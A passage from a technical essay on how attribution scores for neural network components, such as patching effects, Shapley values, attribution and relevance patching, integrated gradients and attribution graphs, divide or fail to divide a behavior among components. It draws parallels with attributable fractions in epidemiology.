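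The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, copying repeated words, and tracking which object is in which box. The learned rankings were slightly better than single-head noising at disabling a behavior. On a second measure, how well the top heads preserve the behavior, both methods averaged 0.59 when JuntaLearner used one fixed setting per model. A third measure subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the intended one. The averages on this measure were 0.48 and 0.47, but the worst result among the 15 combinations of model and task was 0.21 for JuntaLearner and 0.12 for single-head noising.

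The advantage was clearest in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, where JuntaLearner led on all three measures when the tasks were pooled. It took at most 16 minutes per task in that model, compared with 97 for noising every head separately. The two rankings were nearly equal in GPT-2 small. JuntaLearner was slower in both smaller models.

None of the fixed settings used witnesses. Holding all eligible witnesses made all three measures worse in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3-1.7B, it reduced damage to other tasks relative to damage to the intended task, but worsened the other two measures. So the gains in GPT-2 small and Llama came from patching heads in sets, which can expose a backup without holding any witnesses.

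### What a witnessed score can answer

This poor result partly reflects what the tests measured. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether a ranking could be used to disable a behavior by corrupting the top heads and letting all other heads react. Witnesses exclude those reactions by design. Someone who wants to switch off L9H9 needs to know that the score will fall by about 0.3 logits, just as the health planner needs the excess fraction. The larger witnessed score would predict the effect of removal poorly.

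The witnessed score has difficulty with components that counteract others, even when it is used to identify which component did the work. In one small network, a main component writes 1, and a backup writes 1 only if the main component is missing. In another, based on an example from Rushing and Nanda, a later component always cancels 70 percent of what the main component writes.

| Second component | Clean score | Score without main component | Noising effect | Effect with second component held |
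|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opponent | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

With the backup, the witnessed effect of 1 makes sense because the main component supplied the entire clean score. With the opponent, the same effect is more than three times the clean score. The opponent cancelled most of the main component's output in the clean run, and when held fixed it keeps subtracting 0.7 even though there is nothing left to cancel. Ordinary noising gives the net contribution of 0.3. If Ahmad and colleagues are right that most compensation comes from opponents, large witnessed scores will often include work that never reached the output.

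Witnesses also don't solve overdetermination. If both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment and we hold Billy's rock to what it actually did, it still breaks the bottle without Suzy's. The OR network has the same problem, but JuntaLearner can detect both of its components at once by using larger sets.

The choice of witnesses matters most for early heads. An S-inhibition head affects the answer mainly by steering the name movers. If we hold the name movers at their clean values, we block that route to the output, and the head's score drops towards zero for the opposite reason to L9H9's. Holding everything downstream leaves only a component's direct effect, which is small for such a head. This may be one reason holding all eligible heads made the rankings worse in two of the three models. To hold the substitutes and leave the routes free, a researcher has to know which later heads are substitutes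 and which are routes. Greenland and Robins reached a similar limit with the leukemia cases, where the etiologic fraction could not be calculated without assumptions about how radiation causes the disease.

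## What does a Shapley value do with the shared part?

A court that divides damages among several defendants needs shares that add up to the whole, and a researcher may want the same for the components of a network. Both must then decide how to divide the part that occurs only when several causes act together. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the study of groups whose members can achieve more together than alone. Each member's share of the group's payoff is the amount that member adds on average over all the orders in which the members could join the group.

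### Averaging over orders

In a network, the members are components, and the payoff of a set S is its coalition value v(S). Suppose a researcher first overwrites every component with its corrupted value, then stops overwriting them one at a time, in a random order. The Shapley value of component i, written φ(i), is the average change in the score when i joins. For n components,

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

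where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The first factor is the fraction of orders in which the members of S, and no others, come before i. Two components have only two orders, so

φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A,B) − v(B)].

For smoking and alcohol, v is the number of cancer cases with a given set of exposures. Smoking adds 3 cases if it comes first and 9 if alcohol is already present, an average of 6. Alcohol adds 2 or 8 cases, an average of 5. These averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 11, the number of cases that removing both exposures would prevent. They are 50 and 42 percent of the 12 cases, compared with attributable fractions of 75 and 67 percent.

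### Where the equal split comes from

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(none). Machine learning researchers also call this completeness.
- Symmetry: two components get equal shares if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a component gets zero if it adds nothing to any set.
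- Linearity: if one score is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares. For example, the shares for an average over prompts are the averages of the shares for each prompt.

No other rule satisfies all four. The joint terms m(T) make the reason easy to see. By linearity, we can divide each joint term separately and add up the results. Components outside T contribute nothing to m(T), so they receive none of it. The members of T are interchangeable, because the term appears only when all of them are present, so they receive equal amounts. By efficiency, these amounts add up to m(T). Therefore

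φ(i) = Σ m(T) / |T|, over all sets T that contain i.

Without the division by |T|, the same sum would be the noising effect of i. In the cancer example, the Shapley value assigns smoking its own 3 cases plus half of the 6 joint cases, and alcohol its own 2 plus the other half.

The equal split follows from symmetry, which is a decision about how to treat causes that a case needs equally. Without linearity, the other three axioms do not settle the division. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative rule that satisfies those three: null players get nothing, and all other players share the total equally. Few people would prefer this rule, which would give smoking and alcohol 5.5 cases each although smoking causes more cases on its own.

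### Average attributable fractions

Epidemiologists arrived at the same average by considering campaigns that remove one exposure after another. In 1995 Eide and Gefeller introduced the average attributable fraction, the mean of an exposure's sequential attributable fractions over all orders of removal. In 1997 Land and Gefeller connected the problem to Shapley's work. They studied four risk factors for heart attacks: smoking and abnormal levels of LDL, VLDL and HDL cholesterol. Removing all four would lower the rate of heart attacks by 77 percent.

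In *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, Kargin (2003) reports how the 77 percent was divided and introduces a measure of how much each factor's contribution varies with the order in which the factors are added.

| Risk factor | Shapley value (percent) | Standard deviation across orders |
|---|---|---|
| LDL | 40.5 | 11.8 |
| Smoking | 21.1 | 11.0 |
| VLDL | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| HDL | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| **Sum** | **77.0** | |

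If the factors' effects were additive, every standard deviation would be zero, because a factor would contribute the same amount in any order. In the cancer example, the standard deviation is 3 cases for both smoking and alcohol. Kargin also uses these figures in a significance test, which only LDL and smoking pass. This use is doubtful because the variation comes from interactions between the factors, and a study with more patients would not reduce it.

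In *Multiple Interacting Risk Factors*, Price and MacNicoll (2015) compared the game-theory allocation with a simpler method that divides each interaction among its factors by chosen weights. They found that the two methods are the same when the weights are equal, and concluded that the real problem is to choose meaningful weights. One alternative they discuss is to weight each factor by its individual risk. In the cancer example, smoking alone causes 3 cases and alcohol alone causes 2, so these weights would divide the 6 joint cases into 3.6 and 2.4. The totals would be 6.6 cases for smoking and 4.4 for alcohol, instead of 6 and 5.

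With more factors, the choice of weights can change the ranking. Suppose A alone causes 3 cases, B alone causes 2, C alone causes 8, and B and C together cause another 4. B ranks ahead of A under equal weights, which give it 4 cases, but behind A under proportional weights, which give it 2.8.

The average becomes harder to calculate when risk factors alter one another. Ferguson and colleagues handle this with a model of which factors cause which. To remove a poor diet, they simulate a population that eats well, including the lower blood pressure that follows, and then simulate who has a stroke. They next remove high blood pressure from this healthier population. The coalition value works the same way in a network, because unpatched components recompute their outputs.

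Ten risk factors can be removed in 3,628,800 orders, so the authors recommend averaging over at least 1,000 random ones. They found that ignoring the causal links between factors can badly distort the sequential fractions but may affect the averages less, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O'Connell, 2024) describes software that calculates joint, sequential and average fractions together. A health authority that has already chosen an order for its campaigns should not rely on the average, because it includes orders the authority will never follow.

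### Reporting the joint class separately

Causal-pie weights also add up to 100 percent, but they leave the joint cases undivided. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, by Lee and Wu, applies them to oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan, many of whom smoke and some of whom chew betel quid, a preparation of areca nut.

| Exposures in the pie | Share of deaths (percent) |
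|---|---|
| Smoking only | 19.7 |
| Betel quid only | 18.5 |
| Both | 27.1 |
| Neither | 34.7 |

Lee and Wu point out that ending betel chewing would prevent 18.5 + 27.1 = 45.6 percent of these deaths. Ending smoking would prevent 46.8 percent. The Shapley values would be 32.1 percent for betel quid and 33.3 percent for smoking. A reader can calculate all of these numbers from the four weights, but cannot use the two Shapley values alone to recover the 27.1 percent of deaths that require both exposures, or the percentage that ending either habit would prevent.

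The drawback is that each additional exposure doubles the number of classes, so the paper's second example, with five risk factors for esophageal cancer, has 32. Smoking appears in half of them. The class with smoking alone accounts for 16.3 percent of deaths, all the classes with smoking together account for 39.1 percent, and dividing each class equally among its members would give smoking 26.6 percent. To fill in the 32 classes from published fractions, Lee and Wu had to assume that the exposures occur independently and multiply one another's effects. They leave open how to divide a joint class among its exposures.

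### From lesions to neurons

Researchers who study networks knew of this work in epidemiology. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) cites *Averaging attributable fractions in the multifactorial situation* (Gefeller, Land and Eide, 1998).

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the method to a much larger network, the image classifier Inception-v3. The players were its 17,216 filters, units that each respond to one pattern anywhere in an image, and the score was the whole network's accuracy. To remove a filter, they fixed its output at its average. Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. They also used Shapley values to find filters responsible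 for errors in a face recognition model that was biased against Black women. Removing a few of those filters reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy.

These experiments test the ranking of the filters, but not the accuracy of their shares. A filter could rank near the top even if removing it reduced performance by much more or much less than its share.

### The cost of sampling

An exact calculation requires the coalition value of every subset of components. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that is 2¹⁴⁴ values, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers therefore sample random orders of the components. Each order takes about one run per component and gives one contribution for each, so 1,000 orders of 144 heads require about 144,000 runs for every prompt.

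Like sequential attributable fractions, the contributions in any single order add up to the full total. An estimate from one order therefore has the correct total even if every share is far off, so a correct total doesn't show that enough orders were sampled.

Ghorbani and Zou used two shortcuts. For each order, they removed filters from the full network in turn, and once accuracy fell below a threshold they counted all further contributions as zero. They also stopped sampling a filter once they were confident whether it belonged in the top 100. In a network with 2,976 filters, the second shortcut reduced the samples from around 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the slower one. The first shortcut saved roughly another factor of ten.

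The first shortcut is reasonable for an image classifier's accuracy, which stays low once enough filters are gone. It would be risky for a logit difference. In the IOI experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, noising the circuit lowered the score. Noising the other 118 heads afterward raised it by 1.08 logits, which a method that stopped at the low point would miss.

### Heads and the inputs of heads

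The exact calculation is cheap if there are only a few players. An attention head has three kinds of input. It compares a query vector, computed at the current position, with key vectors from the current and earlier positions to decide where to attend, and then copies a mixture of the value vectors from those positions. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, treat query (Q), key (K) and value (V) as three players. They run each head with all eight combinations of clean and corrupted inputs, and calculate

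φ(Q) = ⅓ [v(Q) − v(none)] + ⅙ [v(Q,K) − v(K)] + ⅙ [v(Q,V) − v(V)] + ⅓ [v(Q,K,V) − v(K,V)],

with matching formulas for K and V. Here v measures how well the head's output aligns with the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one, so the shares describe the head's own output and leave out its effects through later heads.

On the IOI task, the query has the largest share in name mover heads, and the key has the largest share in S-inhibition heads. The first result fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which earlier heads steer the name movers' attention. But the split also depends on the corrupted prompt. If the two prompts are identical up to the second mention of a name, so are the keys and values at the first two names. A name mover that attends only to those names can then differ between runs only through its query.

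Researchers have to approximate Shapley values for whole heads. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimates them for all 704 heads of the small language model TinyLlama on 500 mathematical word problems, and finds the most important heads in layers 8 to 16 of 22. Its pairwise approximation is exact only if no joint term involves more than two heads. *MinShap* (2026) adapts the Shapley value to redundant features and describes how to apply it to heads, MLP layers or circuits. It assumes that a component that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set containing it. The AND network violates this assumption, since A adds nothing until B is present. *MinShap* acknowledges that strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions and changes after ablation can also break it.

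Some Shapley values reported for attention heads describe a separate classifier, not the language model that contains the heads. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict, from a code-writing model's attention patterns, whether its next token would be correct. They then used SHAP, a popular method for calculating Shapley values of a model's inputs, to divide the classifier's prediction among the heads. A high value means that a head's pattern helps the classifier recognize a correct answer. Zeroing a few heads with extreme values in the code-writing model improved its accuracy whether the values were positive or negative, so the sign of a head's value did not predict whether removing the head would help. Zeroing more heads eliminated every correct prediction. *Gradient-Stable Attention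 Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) also calculates SHAP values of heads in a classifier of this kind.

### Four networks with the same shares

Dividing joint terms equally makes the shares add up but hides how the components work together. The table compares four of the two-component networks from earlier.

| Network | Shapley values of A and B | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | 50 and 50 | 100 | 0 |
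| Either enough (OR) | 50 and 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Chain (A feeds B) | 50 and 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Plain sum | 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 |

A researcher who knows only that A has a Shapley share of 50 percent can't tell whether removing A would destroy the behavior, halve it or leave it unchanged. The share equals the effect of removing A only in the case where the behavior halves, which is what happens when the components' contributions simply add.

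In the cancer example, no single campaign prevents the 6 cases that smoking receives, because ending smoking prevents either 9 or 3. The IOI experiment gives a more extreme case. With the circuit as one player and the other 118 heads as the second, the joint terms are 2.24, −1.08 and 2.52 logits. The Shapley values are therefore

circuit: 2.24 + 1.26 = 3.50

other heads: −1.08 + 1.26 = 0.18.

The Shapley values add up to the correct total of 3.68. The other heads receive only 5 percent of it because their share averages two large effects with opposite signs, 1.44 logits with the circuit intact and −1.08 without it. A share near zero therefore does not mean that a component has no effect, even though the null player axiom guarantees that a component with no effect gets zero.

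Averaging can also reveal components that patching one component at a time would miss. If a behavior needs any two of three components, noising or denoising just one of them has no effect, but each has a Shapley value of 33 percent.

### Splitting a component changes its share

The shares also depend on how the researcher divides the network into players. For example, the researcher could count two parts of A as separate players, which doesn't change what the network computes. The table gives the percentage share of A, or the total for its two parts when they are counted separately.

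| How the researcher counts A | AND with B | OR with B | Plain sum with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one component | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| As two halves, both needed | 67 | 33 | 50 |
| As two copies, either enough | 33 | 67 | 50 |

When A is split into two halves, the behavior of the AND network requires three players instead of two. Each gets a third of the credit, so A's total rises to two thirds. In the OR network, A and B each supply 100 percent of the behavior on their own, and the Shapley value divides the overlap of −100 percent equally among the three players. Two of them are now halves of A, so A's share of the deduction is two thirds and its total is 33 percent. The plain sum has no joint term between A and B, so splitting A doesn't change A's total.

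The bottom left entry corresponds to an example that Kumar and colleagues take from the philosophy of explanation. A beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. This beetle has both. Its wings would be normal at another temperature, but they would still be long if it lacked one of the mutations. People therefore tend to prefer temperature as the explanation for its long wings. The Shapley values are 67 percent for temperature and 17 percent for each mutation. If we counted the mutations as one factor, temperature would drop to 50 percent, although nothing about the beetle had changed.

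Kumar and colleagues describe a similar problem with duplicated inputs. If a model uses a sensitive feature and a second feature that always equals it, two audits of the same predictions can give different results depending on whether they count one feature or two. As a remedy, Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed in 2019 to give up symmetry and average only over orders that fit the known causes and effects. In the chain, for instance, if we always remove A before B, A gets 100 percent and B gets nothing. This method requires knowing the causal structure, which in a network is often what the researcher is trying to find out.

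### Which game?

The four axioms allow only one division once v is fixed, but they do not determine v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this undermines the uniqueness result, because researchers have defined v in many ways for the same model and obtained very different answers.

One common version sets v(S) to the model's average output over all data points that share the values in S. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with a model that computes y² and ignores a second input, x. In the data, x = 5 occurs only with y = 5, and this combination is very rare. The output there is 25, the average output is about 2.5, and each input gets half the difference. The ignored input x gets 11.25 because knowing that x = 5 is enough to know that y = 5. In a model that predicts diabetes progression, this version assigned nonzero scores to seven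 inputs that the model did not use.

They solve this by choosing a single baseline input and defining v(S) as the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. They prove a separate uniqueness theorem for this version, which gave zero to the seven unused inputs. The coalition value for patching has the same form, with the corrupted run as the baseline, so a patching study that states its corrupted prompt avoids much of the ambiguity, though it still has to choose that prompt and the list of components.

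Sundararajan and Najmi treat efficiency as part of the problem, because the aim is to divide the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline. They consider linearity desirable because attributions impose a linear description on the model and should at least preserve any existing linear structure. These are good reasons if the aim is to divide the difference, but they do not help someone who wants to know what a particular change would do.

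### Can the shares answer other questions?

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this objection with a model of one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². Someone with x = 1 gets a score of 2. If x varies in the population with mean 0 and variance 1, the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of x is +2. The score is at its maximum, so any change in x would lower it, but the person might conclude from the Shapley value that raising x would raise the score. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study of data scientists, many of whom did not accurately understand what SHAP values represent but still used them to judge whether a model was ready for deployment.

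*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a formal version of the objection. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, a method that adds up slopes between a baseline and the input. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. For any two ways a model might respond to a feature near a given input, such as rising and falling, a rich enough class of models contains one model of each kind with the same attribution for that feature. A test that uses only the attribution therefore can't be guaranteed to tell the two kinds apart better than guessing.

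The guarantee concerns the worst case, but the problem also appears on average. For a simple family of one-input models with a randomly drawn coefficient, the attribution had the opposite sign from the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time. In experiments with neural networks on eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing when used to decide whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the model was sensitive to it. Simple gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the relevant changes.

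The theorem does not apply directly to patching, because it requires features that can take many values and a patched component can take only two. The four networks with equal shares illustrate the same point for two values.

A defender can reply that these tests use small changes near an input, whereas a Shapley value divides the difference between that input and a baseline. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) counts a feature as important if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, much as a slice belongs to a causal pie. Shapley values can fail this standard, and the paper considers the similar reply that they measure something else. It answers that it is hard to see what they could measure without misleading the people who rely on them. This goes too far, because an average over all orders of removal has a clear meaning, although it is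 not what most people want to know when they ask which feature matters.

The defense is weaker when we ask what actually produced an outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her without looking at her score. SHAP divides the responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit. If the baseline is a man with good credit, this is the OR network, since being a woman or having bad credit would each have been enough for a rejection. The coalition values are the same whether or not the bank checked her credit, so no way of dividing them could show that her credit played no part. The paper's alternative, like the witnessed effects in patching, holds selected facts fixed, such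 as the fact that Alice never failed a credit check.

The Shapley value is easier to defend when there is a fixed sum to divide, as in the compensation programs and lawsuits that Price and MacNicoll mention. If the 11 preventable cancers carry equal damages, a tobacco company would pay for 6 and a distiller for 5. A researcher deciding which head to remove has no such sum, and can measure the effect of removing a head in one run per prompt.

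## Which other scores add up by construction, and what do they measure?

Calculating Shapley values takes many runs per prompt. Several scores that need less computation also add up to a fixed total, or look as if they should. Each gets its total by holding part of the network fixed or by choosing a path between the two prompts, and that choice also determines what the scores leave out.

### Direct logit attribution

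The simplest score follows from the residual stream, whose final value is a sum of component outputs. If we hold the normalization divisor s at its value in the run, the behavior score is

y = c + w · (x₀ + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / s,

where x₀ is the token vector, h₁ to hₙ are the outputs of all the components, w is the direction that favors the right answer over the wrong one, and c is a constant. Direct logit attribution gives component i the score w · hᵢ / s. Together with the token vector's share and the constant, these scores add up exactly to y. The total is the score of one run, not the gap between two runs.

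The method counts what a component writes directly to the output and omits the component's effects through later components. In the earlier residual-stream example, the stream starts at 1, A adds a copy of that value, and B adds half of the new sum.

| Part | Direct contribution | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 3 |
| A | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **3** | **5.5** |

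The direct contributions add up to the score of 3. But the method credits B with all of B's output, even though B computed half of it from A's output. In the chain, where the score copies B and B copies A, the method would give B all the credit and A none, although corrupting either one destroys the behavior.

Direct contributions also treat the divisor as fixed, but removing a head changes the divisor, which usually makes up for part of the loss. So a direct contribution is an exact term in a sum, but it can poorly predict the effect of removing the component.

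### Attribution patching

Attribution patching includes effects through later components, but only estimates them. Its score for a component is

(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient,

where the gradient lists how fast the behavior score changes as each entry of the activation changes. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all components at once, so the method needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass instead of one run per component. For every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching. Taking the gradient in the corrupted run estimates denoising effects, and taking it in the clean run estimates noising effects.

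The scores of heads in the same layer add up, so the scores of all the heads in layer 7 sum to the score of that attention layer. Nanda points out that this does not work for heads in different layers, such as one in layer 7 and another in layer 8. Even within a layer, the sum is only an estimate of the effect of patching the whole layer, and the actual effect may differ.

The product f = x₁ · x₂ is the AND network extended to intermediate input values. Let both inputs be 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, so f goes from 0 to 1. The slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁. In the clean run both slopes are 1, so each input scores 100 percent and the total is 200 percent. In the corrupted run both slopes are 0, so the total is 0. Each score exactly matches the effect of patching that input alone, because f is linear in each input when the other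 is fixed. The totals differ from 100 percent because single patches count the joint term twice or not at all.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives a business example with the same problem. A firm's spending on a foreign good is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86. Multiplying each factor's change by its slope at the final values attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate, a total of 130.5. Using the slopes at the initial values gives 1, 44 and 2, a total of 47.

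### Where the slope misleads

Gradients can also give the wrong score for a single component. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The function changes by 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but its slope at 2 is zero, so x gets no credit.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that attention heads often cause this error. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in its query or key has almost no effect. The estimate is then close to zero, even if replacing the whole query would move the attention elsewhere. To fix this, they recalculated the attention weights with the patched query or key and used the gradient only for the rest of the network.

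Kramár and colleagues also found components whose direct effect nearly cancels their effect through later layers. Suppose the two effects are 1.00 and −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the second is misestimated by 10 percent, as −0.99, the estimated total drops to 0.01. To find such components, they repeated the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaged the absolute values of the results. This disrupts the cancellation, but absolute values discard the sign, so the scores can no longer add up to a total in which some effects are negative.

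That didn't matter for their purpose, which was to make a shortlist. Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, far too many to patch one at a time, so they proposed ranking the components by the estimates and then patching those at the top.

### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced for the inputs of a network, restores completeness by measuring the slope all the way from the baseline to the input. The score of input i is

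(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x,

where x is the actual input and x′ is the baseline. For a small step along the line, the change in f is the sum, over all inputs, of the slope times the change in that input. Adding up the steps gives the whole change in f, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). This works for any function that is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere, however strongly its inputs interact. In practice the average comes from a limited number of points, so the total is only approximately right.

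For the product, x₁ = x₂ = t along the straight line, with t going from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to either input is t, which averages ½, so each input gets 50 percent. For the firm's spending, the straight-line method gives 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate, which add up to 86.

Any other path from the same start to the same end also gives the correct total but can divide it differently. In the last row below, x₁ = t and x₂ = t², so x₂ starts slowly and catches up at the end.

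| Where we take the slopes of x₁ · x₂ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted end only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean end only | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Straight line | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Change x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Change x₂ first, then x₁ | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Curve x₂ = x₁² | 33 | 67 | 100 |

When x₁ changes first, x₂ is still 0, so f stays the same and x₁'s attribution is 0. The whole increase occurs while x₂ changes. Attributable fractions have the same problem with which campaign comes first, but a path can also mix the two changes in any proportion.

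Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always treats symmetric inputs alike. They also wrote that only path methods satisfy completeness and three other axioms. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) corrects this, since averages over several paths also satisfy the axioms. The Shapley value is one such average, taken over the paths that change one input at a time. For the product, averaging the fourth and fifth rows of the table gives 50 + 50, the same as the straight line.

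Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods always agree on functions built from products of different inputs, plus any separate function of each input, but can disagree on any other function. For example, they disagree on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line between these points, where x₁ is always the smaller, so it gives x₁ all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. But in a linear model with a baseline of zero, removing inputs one at a time, multiplying each input by its gradient, and using integrated gradients all produce the Shapley values, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) proves.

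### The same name inside the network

Researchers have adapted integrated gradients to internal components in several ways, and not all of them keep the original's completeness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these adaptations.

Conductance is the closest to the original. It measures how much of the change in the output flows through a given component as the whole input moves from the baseline to its actual value. The conductances add up to the total if we include everything that carries information past one point in the network. But if we add up components from successive layers, we count the same flow repeatedly, so a chain of two components again totals 200 percent. A second version averages a component's gradient along this path, then multiplies the average by the component's total change. This is a good approximation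 if the component changes at a steady rate, but otherwise the total can be off.

A third version, IG-activations, moves one component at a time from its corrupted to its clean value while the prompt stays clean. Only that component is varied along the path, so by the completeness argument its score is the whole difference between the two ends, which is exactly its noising effect. IG-activations therefore gives 100 + 100 percent for the AND network. It estimates patching more accurately than a single gradient does, so its scores have the same wrong total as patching.

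### Relevance patching

Relevance patching still needs only a single backward pass, but it changes the rules for passing credit backward. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant. The rules treat attention weights and normalization divisors as constants, which makes these steps linear. They also treat the curved part of each neuron's response as a constant multiplier.

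Products need a separate rule. In many recent models, an MLP layer multiplies two quantities that it computes from the same input. Multiplying each input by its slope counts a product twice, as at the clean end of x₁ · x₂, so each pass through such a layer would double the credit. The "half rule" divides the gradient by two, which changes the credits in that example from 100 + 100 to 50 + 50. Arora and colleagues prove that this restores completeness from layer to layer. The rule applies the Shapley value's equal split during the backward pass.

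Their proof applies when the method multiplies each activation by its coefficient, which is equivalent to using a baseline of zero. If the method instead multiplies the coefficient by the difference in activation between two prompts, the scores can again fail to add up. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes the coefficients in the corrupted run to estimate denoising effects. For the product, both scores are then zero, so their total is still zero after halving.

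Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with real patching effects on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention layers. Correlation does not test the size of the scores. If the effects of single patches total more than 100 percent, scores that total 100 percent cannot all equal those effects, however well the two correlate.

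A score also doesn't need to be complete to rank components well. Arora and colleagues tested relevance patching on a benchmark that measures how far the performance of circuits of different sizes departs from that of the full model, where 0 is best. On five tasks in Llama 3.1, relevance patching and a version of ordinary attribution patching both averaged 0.08, while random circuits averaged 0.74.

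In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used relevance patching only as a "hypothesis generator". They ranked the neurons of Pythia-1b by how much each helps a verb agree with its subject, then tested groups of the top neurons by averaging out their activations or swapping them between singular and plural sentences. These group interventions, rather than the scores, are the evidence for their finding that 18 neurons and one attention head account for most of the behavior.

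### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that makes the sums exact at every step inside the model, not only at the output. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the MLP layers whose units are learned features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Only about a hundred features are active at each token.

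An attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another on a single prompt. The edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s times the weight that connects them, and

input to t = sum of all edges into t.

Feature t is active if this input exceeds a threshold. The sum is exact because Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values for that prompt, which makes everything between one feature and the next linear.

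The substitute reproduces the MLP layers imperfectly, with a normalized error of 21.7 percent in the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku. To make the activations and logits match the real model exactly, the researchers add the missing part back as a constant for each prompt. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Their contributions count towards the totals, but nobody can trace them further back. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell from the graph why the model refused.

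Fixing the attention patterns leaves out more, and the omission is harder to notice. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to this output. But an induction head found "Sally" by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt", and the graph has no edge for that match. The edges still add up exactly, so there is no shortfall to show that half of the explanation is missing.

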